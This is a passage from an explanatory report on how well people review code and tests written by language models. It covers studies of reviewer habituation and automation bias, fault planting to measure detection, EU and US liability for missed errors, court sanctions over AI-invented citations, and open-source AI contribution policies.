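| Chance that review catches it | 60% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 42 |
| Reverts because of these errors (one in ten) | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Reverts for other reasons (2% of changes) | 20 | 60 |
| **Revert rate** | **2.08%** | **2.14%** |

More than five times as many errors get through, but the revert rate hardly changes, because most reverts happen for other reasons and dividing by a larger number of changes hides the growth in errors. He and colleagues mention the problem with the larger denominator and say they can't rule out a loss of quality. To find out, a company would have to look for the errors, for example by having someone review a random sample of silently approved changes again with plenty of time.

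### Conflicting counts from open source

Public projects provide far more data, but the results conflict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during seven months of 2025. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell by half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

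Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were getting used to agents and inspecting their work less. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but kept inspecting as closely. But reviewers comment partly on faults, so if the agents' code improved during 2025, equally careful reviewers would have commented less and approved more. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't tell whether the reviewers became less careful or the code got better.

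Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend in a different set of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Both results could be true, since a project can have someone review every change while the reviewers pay less attention.

The answer also depends on whom researchers count as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent; the corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

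Other counts vary just as much. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though it notes that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI got no review or comment from anybody else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human-written ones. That doesn't necessarily mean they got more human attention, because agents also comment, and they wrote 72% of the review comments in the popular projects from the first study.

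*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where AI-written changes were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. This comparison is fragile, because the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, which suggests that reviewers have less attention for each line, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

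### Why more output could mean weaker review

Agarwal and colleagues couldn't explain what was happening from the counts alone, so they collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to see what programmers say about it. They had a language model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100, then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a map of 67 causes and effects. Four paths on the map directly concern whether a reviewer finds an error.

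- **Load.** When more code arrives and the reviewers have no more time, they skim. Long hours of reviewing also tire them and make them less willing to do it well.
- **Plausibility.** Clean, conventional code puts reviewers off their guard. The €24.30 test has a sensible name, a tidy layout and an ordinary-looking amount.
- **Lost intent.** No person decided why the code is the way it is, so the reviewer has nobody to ask. Even a reviewer who makes a full effort may have nothing to compare the code with.
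- **Skill.** People learn a program by writing and reviewing it. If they skim this month's changes, they understand less of the program next month and are worse at reviewing it.

The third path matters most for the refund tests because it is the oracle problem again. More time wouldn't help a tester who has only the code to check the tests against. If she has the refund policy, the main obstacles are load and plausibility, which time and suspicion can reduce. Programmers in the sample who treated a model's code as the work of an overconfident junior said they read it more closely and more slowly.

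The map also gives a reason to keep people accountable for what they approve. Some programmers said review improves when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, because people take more care over work they will have to answer for. If they are right, d depends partly on who is accountable.

All of this evidence is opinion, sorted with the help of a language model. Some of the posts are advertising, models may have written others, and people who post about code review probably care about it more than most. Agarwal and colleagues present the map as a set of claims to test. The map is useful for deciding what to measure and for explaining how two honest teams can report opposite experiences.

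### People who see a wrong answer first

Experiments can test the plausibility path directly, because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong. Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" for a broader tendency to adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning about the question. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person remains in charge of the reasoning.

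Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

In the main experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

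In another experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They adopted wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% versus 74.6%), but when they rejected one, they more often failed to find the right answer. A rushed tester might sense that €24.30 is wrong and replace it with another wrong amount.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They still accepted most of the wrong answers they saw, but they rejected 42.3%, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it can't show which helped.

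We can't conclude that d is 0.2 for a tester, because the participants weren't reviewers, the puzzles were designed to tempt them into the same mistake the chatbot made, and they had little to lose. A tester has a refund policy to consult and knows that checking is her job. But the chatbot was wrong about half the time, which gave people many chances to catch it. If one test in eighty is wrong, the tester may see dozens of correct ones first and have much less reason to be suspicious.

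A reviewer can also say she can't judge a test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. If reviewers behave the same way, a colleague who doesn't know the discount rules may be more likely to approve the model's amount than to send it to someone who knows them.

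*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists an older study by Perry and colleagues in which 36% of people with an AI assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, compared with 7% of those without one. Wu and colleagues add that the assisted group was more likely to believe its code was secure. The 36% figure is out of date because the assistant was an early model. The misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss because Shaw and Nave found it with a later model and a different task.

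*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) studied a task closer to the refund tests. Thirty people wrote tests with a language model's help, and the researchers ran the tests on 37 versions of a program, each with one planted defect. They compared the results with those of 48 people who had written tests by hand in an earlier experiment. They also inspected 158 tests that failed on the version without planted defects. Some of these contradicted the program's documentation, so people had submitted tests with wrong expected results even though the documentation gave the right ones. This doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors, since the participants may have written some of the wrong tests themselves. Measuring that would require giving people model-written tests, a few of them known to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they find.

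### Smaller changes

Research from before language models found that the size of a change affects what reviewers catch. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that large changes are hard to review. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The shop could ask the model for the refund tests in eight batches of ten, each covering one clause of the policy. The tester would then have only one rule to keep in mind at a time and could stop between batches. But at five minutes a test, all eighty would still take nearly seven hours. If she has only an afternoon, smaller batches just make it clearer which tests she didn't reach. Splitting the tests also makes it harder to see errors that come from a combination, such as the repeated payment request and the slow query that together charge a customer twice, so someone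 still has to review the whole set together.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The tester could also hide the model's expected amounts until she has worked out each refund herself. When she then sees that the model's €24.30 differs from her €27, she has to find out why. If she sees €24.30 first, she will do the arithmetic only if the figure makes her suspicious.

Shaw and Nave's results fit this idea but don't test it. In the third experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at most once did about equally well whether its answers would have been right or wrong. Those who consulted it more often did far worse when it was wrong. But people chose whether to consult it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and nobody had to answer before consulting it.

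Hiding the amounts adds little work if the tester was going to calculate each refund anyway. It is less useful for finding a missing test, unless she first lists the situations the policy covers. It also doesn't suit output with many acceptable forms, such as a script, because she can't write a whole script just to compare it with the model's.

For such output, a tool could instead ask her a question before letting her approve it. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares a prompt about an AI plan's assumptions with one that asks "what if" questions. For a refund test, a better question might be "Which clause of the policy gives this amount?", because she can't answer it by rereading the test.

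### Planted faults

A shop that plants wrong amounts among the tests can estimate d for its own reviewers. If a tester finds *k* of *n* planted faults, her detection rate is about k/n. If she also finds *g* real errors, and real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, then

**total real errors ≈ g × n / k**

Suppose she finds six of ten planted faults and three real ones. The estimate of d is 0.6, so the batch probably contained about 3 / 0.6 = 5 real errors, of which two remain. Ten planted faults are too few for a precise estimate, because finding six is consistent with a true rate from 26% to 88%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 26%, eight or nine real errors would remain. If she found 30 of 50 planted faults, the range would narrow to 45% to 74%. The shop could reach 50 by planting a few in each batch over several months.

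Review is still worthwhile at the low end. With the earlier figures for the refund tests (p = 0.05, L = €200,000, c = €400), it pays for itself as long as d is above 0.04. But the lower d is, the less safe the tests are after review.

| | d = 0.60 | d = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented by review | €6,000 | €2,600 |
| Cost of review | €400 | €400 |
| Average loss that remains | €4,000 | €7,400 |

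If d is 0.26, the model's tests cost the shop €7,800 on average, even after review. Writing them by hand for €1,000 would then be cheaper unless the tester had more than a 3.4% chance of leaving a serious error. That threshold is twice the one at d = 0.6.

Reviewers can also use planted faults to learn how well they are doing, which they rarely find out otherwise. The tester could see the same evening which ones she missed. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some reason to hope this would help, though its participants got feedback after every puzzle and also received money.

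The method overestimates reviewers' skill if the planted faults are too easy to spot, such as an expected refund of minus €500. The shop should copy mistakes that models make, such as applying a discount twice, and keep a list of the planted faults so that it can remove them all before the tests go into use. Reviewers who know that a batch contains planted faults may also read it more carefully than usual, so the shop should plant a few in most batches rather than many in one.

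### Rotating reviewers

Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how many agent-written changes any one person reviews, and having someone else re-examine the work of a reviewer who approves many in a row. They didn't test either idea. In their data, among people who reviewed changes from several agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points). If this is habituation, people seem to carry it from one agent to another. Swapping two testers who both review generated tests all day might then achieve little, and they may need some days on other work.

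Rotation also moves testers away from the material they know. The tester who has reviewed refunds for a year knows the policy's odd clauses. A replacement who has only tested page layouts would miss errors that she would catch even on a bad day. The shop could keep her on the refund tests and have a second person who knows the policy recheck a few of her approvals.

A long run of approvals is weak evidence that a reviewer is careless. If 1% of the tests are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row. A team could plant a fault in the next batch and see whether the reviewer catches it.

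## Who answers in law when a reviewed output causes harm

A company can plant faults among its tests to learn how many errors its reviewers miss. If a missed error injures somebody, a court may have to decide who pays. The court's decision often depends more on the kind of harm and who is suing whom than on how carefully anyone reviewed the tests.

Suppose a company in the EU makes an electric pressure cooker whose software keeps the lid locked until the pressure has fallen. Because of a fault, when the software restarts after a power cut, it treats the pot as cold and releases the lock. A language model reads the code and writes 120 tests, one of which expects the lid to unlock after a restart. One of the company's testers approves all 120. Months later, the power fails briefly in a customer's kitchen. The customer opens the lid, and the steam burns his arms and face.

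| Claim | Does the quality of the review matter? |
|---|---|
| Company against the tester, for careless work | Yes |
| Customer against the company, for an employee's carelessness | Yes |
| Customer against the company, for a defective product | No, under EU law |
| Company against the model's supplier | Perhaps, but the contract matters more |

### The tester and her employer

An employee normally owes her employer reasonable care, whether or not her contract mentions it. The tester probably broke that duty if she had plenty of time and approved the tests unread, but probably didn't if she checked them competently and missed an error, because reasonable care doesn't require her to find every one.

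The company could discipline the reviewer for careless work, but it would rarely recover the cost of the accident from her. English law allows such a claim in principle. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had carelessly run over his own father, who worked for the same company, and the House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse his employer. The employer's insurer had brought the claim, and insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring others like it unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. German labour courts divide the loss according to how careless the employee was, and one who was only slightly careless usually pays nothing.

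Under vicarious liability, the customer can claim against the company for its employees' carelessness. The customer still has to show that someone was careless, but it needn't be the tester. If her manager gave her an hour for all 120 tests, the manager may have been careless, and the company is liable for that too. Whether the tester deserves the blame therefore matters more inside the company than to the customer. If she was an independent contractor, the company usually wouldn't be vicariously liable for her mistake, though it could still be liable for its own carelessness.

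### The manufacturer and the injured customer

The customer has an easier claim against the company as the cooker's manufacturer. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets the rules, which member states must write into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December). The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so two identical cookers can fall under different rules if the company supplied one in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

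A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A lid that opens under pressure is unsafe whether or not the tester checked the expected results.

The directive counts software as a product even when a company sells it without a device, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's introductory text also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive makes only certain businesses liable, so the customer can't use it to claim against an employed tester. If the cooker's manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can claim against the importer.

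The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for things used for work. The customer could claim for his burns, the resulting lost wages and a ruined kitchen cupboard, but not for the cooker itself. Only natural persons can claim. If the accident had happened in a restaurant, the injured cook could claim, but the company that owned the restaurant couldn't claim for the evening's lost business.

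The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the directive allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. That evidence could include the tests and the record of who approved them and how long the approvals took. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the cooker was defective.

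He may not need those records, because a court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and a lid that unlocks under pressure looks like one. In a less obvious case, if he faces excessive technical difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the damage, the court presumes whichever he can't prove, as long as he shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

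The company has few defences that depend on testing. It can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is objective, so the tester's failure to find the fault doesn't help the company. Anyone could have found it by unplugging a cooker under pressure and plugging it in again.

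Manufacturers can usually also defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence doesn't cover defects caused by software updates under the manufacturer's control. If an agent had introduced the lid fault in an update two years after the customer bought the cooker, the company would still be liable. It would also be liable if it had failed to supply an update needed for safety.

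The company can't use its terms of sale to exclude or limit this liability, so a line in the manual saying that AI helped test the software would not reduce what it owes the customer. The company also couldn't pay him less because someone else, such as an outside test laboratory, contributed to the accident. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if he was partly at fault, for instance by forcing the lid.

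He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. His right to sue normally ends ten years after the company put the cooker on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### The supplier of the model

The supplier's position is less clear. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but the model and its tests are not part of the cooker; they failed to reveal a fault it already had.

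The customer could argue instead that the model itself was a defective product. He wouldn't need to have bought it, because the directive protects anyone who suffers damage from a defective product. The argument seems weak for a general chatbot, because a court would consider how the supplier presented the model, including any warning to check its answers, and customers can hardly expect every test to be right.

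The argument is stronger if the supplier sold the model specifically for finding safety faults, because the directive requires courts to consider any failure of a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage to fulfil that purpose. The customer would still have to show that a better test would have prevented his injury. Courts have not settled this question because the new directive applies to too few products so far.

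If the supplier were also liable to the customer, the company could pay the customer and then seek a contribution from the supplier. Otherwise, the company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, and contracts for language models often leave the risk with the business using the model. Bach and colleagues point out that OpenAI tells ChatGPT's customers that they use it at their own risk. The directive's ban on disclaimers protects only the injured person, so it doesn't stop two businesses from agreeing who bears the loss between them. National law may override an unfair term, but a company that approved the tests after reading a warning like OpenAI's would be in a weak position.

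Even a supplier of software that is part of the cooker may not have to reimburse the company. If a small firm wrote the lid-control program, the cooker company may have agreed by contract not to claim against it, which the directive allows for small software firms. The customer could still claim in full from either the cooker company or the software firm.

### When the only loss is money

The online shop's refund fault came from the same kind of error, a test that copied a fault from the code, but its customers lost €2.70 each and nobody was hurt. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so they would have to rely on their contract with the shop or on consumer law. Their claim is still straightforward, because the shop underpaid them and owes them the rest whether or not anyone was careless. The main obstacle is that few people would go to court over €2.70.

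A customer who loses money because of wrong information may have to show that whoever provided it was careless. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the wrong information came from a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of getting their ticket. Moffatt booked two flights at the normal price and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

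Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

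The decision shows that a customer may need to know little about a company's internal arrangements. The tribunal didn't ask who had written, tested or approved the chatbot. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it isn't clear that it was a language model. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, and a company that produced its terms might have had a better defence.

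### Negligence in the United States

An American customer with the same burns could sue the company for negligence. He would have to show that it owed him a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that this caused his injury. The quality of the review can decide such a case, because his lawyer would ask why nobody had tested what happens in a power cut, and the company would try to show that its testing was reasonable.

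The review-cost rule resembles a well-known formula for negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected losses it would prevent.

Suppose each new version of the cooker's software has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous fault (*p*), which would cause injuries worth $4 million (*L*). An independent review costs $1,500 (*c*) and catches 60% of these faults (*d*). It therefore prevents an average loss of

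0.001 × 0.6 × $4,000,000 = **$2,400**

Skipping the review would look negligent. As with the refunds, *L* has to include other people's losses as well as the company's own.

The review still misses 40% of the faults, and the missed faults cause an average loss of $1,600 per version. Under a negligence rule, the injured customers bear that loss because the company took reasonable care. If the company is liable even when it was not negligent, it pays for those injuries too. The figures below are averages per version, and assume that every injured customer claims and that courts apply the formula exactly.

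| Rule | Does the company review? | Company pays | Injured customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | $1,500 | $1,600 |
| Negligence | No | $4,000 | $0 |
| Liability without fault | Yes | $3,100 | $0 |
| Liability without fault | No | $4,000 | $0 |

Under both rules, the company saves money by doing the review. Under liability without fault, a careful review is no defence, but it makes accidents rarer, so the company has fewer to pay for.

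American juries seldom do this arithmetic. They are more likely to hear what other manufacturers do and what an expert thinks a reasonable manufacturer would have done. If the company had planted ten faults and found that its tester caught two, the customer could use that result as evidence that the company knew the review was poor. Not measuring wouldn't necessarily protect the company, since the customer could argue that a reasonable company would have known.

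European and US law also differ less than this comparison suggests. Many US states let injured people sue a manufacturer over a defective product without proving carelessness, and Europeans can still bring negligence claims. For purely financial losses like the missing €2.70, many US states restrict negligence claims and leave customers to rely on their contracts.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of an overseer

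The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it isn't mainly a way for injured people to claim compensation. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make effective oversight possible. Article 26 places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the overseer to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that it is going wrong, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Human Oversight*, a summary of the article by the company BAUER GROUP, lists three more requirements: the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

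The deployer has to choose suitable people. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide to compliance, says they need competence, training and authority. Article 26 also requires the deployer to give them the necessary support, which a court might take to include enough time.

These duties address some of the reasons a person can be a supervisor in name only. If they applied to the shop's release system, it would fall short of Article 14, because it would ship at six o'clock whatever the tester clicked, leaving her no power to override it. A display that falsely showed the tests as verified would also keep her from understanding the model's limits.

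The requirement about automation bias looks weaker, because people can be aware of a tendency without resisting it. Hearing about problems with agents didn't seem to make the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey more careful. A provider could add an on-screen warning and change very little about what people approve.

Most testing tools fall outside these rules. A system is usually high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who can get public benefits, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that has to undergo an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. Writing tests isn't on the list, and a test generator performs no safety function inside the cooker.

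Whether an AI system is high-risk can depend on its use. If an AI system inside the cooker decided when the lid was safe to open, it could be high-risk, though the model that wrote its tests probably still wouldn't be. Software that the company used to rate how its testers worked and to decide who got promoted could fall under the rules on employment.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, a breach could also help an injured person claim under the Product Liability Directive, because a court presumes a product is defective if it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. A lawyer could argue that Article 14 is such a requirement for a cooker containing a high-risk system.

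### Courts that hold the signer to a check

Courts have more experience with lawyers who submit a model's output than with testers who approve it. Some lawyers have cited court cases that language models invented. England's High Court of Justice considered two such matters in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The duty also applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work.

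In the first matter, a junior barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied knowingly using AI, and the court never established where the cases came from. The court referred her to her regulator. It also referred the solicitor who had instructed her, because he did too little after the opposing side warned him that nobody could find the cases. It found the paralegal who had passed messages between them "not at fault in any way", because she had followed her supervisor's instructions throughout.

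In the second matter, a client had used AI tools to research his own claim for £89.4 million, and his solicitor had relied on the results. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the claim. The solicitor hadn't known, but the court still found a "lamentable failure" to check and referred him to his regulator.

The US District Court for the District of Kansas went further in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026). One lawyer in a patent case had used ChatGPT without checking its citations, and the others on his team didn't know. The court held that all five lawyers who signed the documents had broken Rule 11, the federal rule under which a lawyer who signs a document certifies having made a reasonable inquiry. One had never looked at the documents. Another had read them in full on the day they were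 due, but hadn't checked any citations because none looked wrong to him.

Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* quotes the judge as saying that everyone who signed had a "nondelegable duty" to make a reasonable inquiry first. But she spared one of the five any further penalty and matched the others' penalties to their roles. *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) gives a total of $12,000 for the four.

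AI review did not protect a lawyer in a New York trademark case from sanctions. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. He then filed more false citations after the court had questioned him. The judge found bad faith and entered judgment against his client because of the lawyer's conduct. In October 2026 the court also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs.

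Judges don't always impose a penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes another New York case in which a lawyer broke Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but the judge imposed no sanction because a warning had already been given. A lawyer's response afterwards can also affect the penalty. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 partly because she hadn't been forthcoming about her use of AI.

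These decisions don't create a similar duty for testers. Lawyers owe special duties to the court, and most testers have no regulator to discipline them. A citation is also easier to check than a set of tests. The lawyer can look up the case and read it, but the cooker's tester has to notice that no test requires the lid to stay locked after a power cut. The closest comparison is with a tester who signs an approval form stating that she has checked every expected result against the requirements when she hasn't. A court might treat her signature as a false statement, however little time she had.

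A Delaware decision from November 2026 shows how a company's controls can affect who pays. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), a senior partner who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee used an AI tool the firm hadn't approved for general use, left the checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and signed the brief. The court fined him $2,500 personally because he couldn't delegate his duty to make sure somebody had properly checked the legal authorities. It didn't penalise the firm, which had trained its staff and required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

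Under the Product Liability Directive, the pressure cooker company would have to compensate the customer even if it had an equally good policy and its tester had ignored it. The Delaware court was deciding whom to punish for a false filing, and punishing a firm that had taken reasonable precautions would have achieved little. The customer, however, needs money for his burns, which cost him the same whatever precautions the company took.

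## What employers, open-source projects and tester certification require

The Delaware law firm avoided a penalty because it had trained its staff and set out in writing who had to check a model's output. Open-source projects and software companies have been writing their own rules. These rules differ on what must be reviewed, who must review it, and who is accountable for the result.

### Making the author read it first

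LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers. Anyone can propose a change to it, and the project's maintainers decide what to accept. During 2025 the project received a growing number of "nuisance contributions" made with language models, and LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* gives this increase as the reason for adopting a formal policy.

LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else in the project to look at it. The rule covers bug reports, design proposals and comments as well as code. The contributor counts as the author, is "fully accountable" for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. Contributors may not use AI to fix problems labelled "good first issue", which the project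 keeps for newcomers to learn from.

The LLVM project calls a contribution "extractive" if someone submits a model's output without reading it, because the maintainers then have to do the design and review work. Under its golden rule, the project should gain more from a contribution than it loses in maintainers' reviewing time.

An invented example shows what the rule changes. Contributors generate 50 patches (small changes to the code), of which ten are good. Each good patch is worth €300 to the project, and reviewing any patch, good or bad, takes €100 of a maintainer's time. If the contributors read their patches first, they discard 36 of the 40 bad ones and one of the good ones.

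| | Sent unread | Read first by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Patches the maintainers receive | 50 | 13 |
| Good patches among them | 10 | 9 |
| Cost of the maintainers' reviews | €5,000 | €1,300 |
| Value of the good patches | €3,000 | €2,700 |
| **Net result for the project** | **−€2,000** | **+€1,400** |

If the authors' reading costs them more than €28 per patch, the whole exercise loses money even in the second column. But that loss falls on the people who decide how many patches to generate, and they can stop generating them.

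LLVM maintainers use the project's golden rule to decide whether a stranger's output deserves review at all, whereas the review-cost rule helps a team decide whether to review output it wants to use. LLVM's policy acknowledges that nobody can objectively weigh a change's size, complexity and usefulness, so it leaves the judgement to the maintainers, who can refuse a patch without first finding a fault in it. They can ask the contributor to justify the change, label it "extractive", and have moderators lock the conversation if the change doesn't improve.

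In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025), Simon Willison asks the same of programmers inside companies. He complains about junior engineers who give their colleagues huge, untested changes and leave the rest to code review, which he calls "a dereliction of duty". He argues that a programmer who supplies no proof shifts the real work to the reviewer. He wants both a test that fails without the change and a manual trial. *Reasonable Doubt* (2026) summarises the trial as putting the system into a known state, running the code and checking that the state has changed as intended. Willison also expects programmers to try unusual cases, but he doesn't explain how to find them, saying only that the skill marks a senior engineer.

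Willison's rule requires evidence that the code works but does not require anyone to read every line, which may be why he could follow the rule while reading less of the code. In May 2026 he said that his professional work with agents had begun to overlap with vibe coding, which he used to consider a very different activity.

### Signing for code a model wrote

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, comply with the licence, and take full responsibility for the contribution. The submitter must also add a line beginning "Signed-off-by", which an AI agent must not add.

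A person who adds a Signed-off-by line to a Linux kernel patch certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The certificate does not cover whether the code works. The kernel lists the duty to review separately, so the signature alone is poor evidence that anyone tested the patch.

The second document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, explains that tools can increase the number of contributions while reviewers' time remains scarce. Contributors should understand their whole submission and be able to defend it. If they can't, they shouldn't submit it, and maintainers may reject it without detailed review. Contributors should also disclose which tools they used, which parts the tools produced, and how they tested the result. Spelling corrections and mechanical renaming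 are exempt. In *Documentation*, the January note introducing the guidelines, Hansen (2026) writes that they contain no fundamentally new rules.

Under the disclosure rule, contributors are supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the model. In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and reviewers almost no information. Corbet (2026) circulated the proposal in *coding-assistants* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting such lines before applying patches, which "would seem to undermine the whole policy".

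Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, replied that an agent can easily add what it was used for, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That would help a reviewer more than the model's name, because a reviewer who sees that a model wrote both the code and its tests knows to check the expected results against another source.

It isn't clear how strictly anyone will apply these rules. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for a written policy at a maintainers' meeting in 2025, promised to document the consensus but did not commit to enforcing it.

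### When reading the code can't help

In June 2025 the QEMU project, whose software lets one type of computer imitate another, adopted a policy of declining contributions that its maintainers believe include or derive from AI-generated content. Kant (2025), commenting on LLVM's draft policy in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, called QEMU's policy "much stricter" and pointed out that it has a section on exceptions. LLVM's final policy has one exception, for a bot that maintains some of the project's build files.

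QEMU refused model-generated contributions mainly because of copyright. Its contributors sign the same certificate of origin as Linux kernel contributors, and its maintainers thought nobody could confidently sign it for a model's output while the legal status of that output was unsettled. More review wouldn't solve this, because a contributor could read and thoroughly test every line without learning that the model had copied a function from a program he had never seen.

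LLVM faces the same uncertainty but holds contributors responsible for making sure that their work contains no copyrighted material they have no right to submit. Its policy doesn't give them a way to detect a violation. QEMU's rule is simpler for maintainers to apply, because they can refuse a patch without judging its quality. But it depends on contributors' honesty, since a short generated patch can look just like one a person wrote.

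### Amazon's outages

Employers, unlike open-source projects, can order people to review, and they control how much time reviewers have. It can be hard to establish what a company has ordered, as with Amazon.

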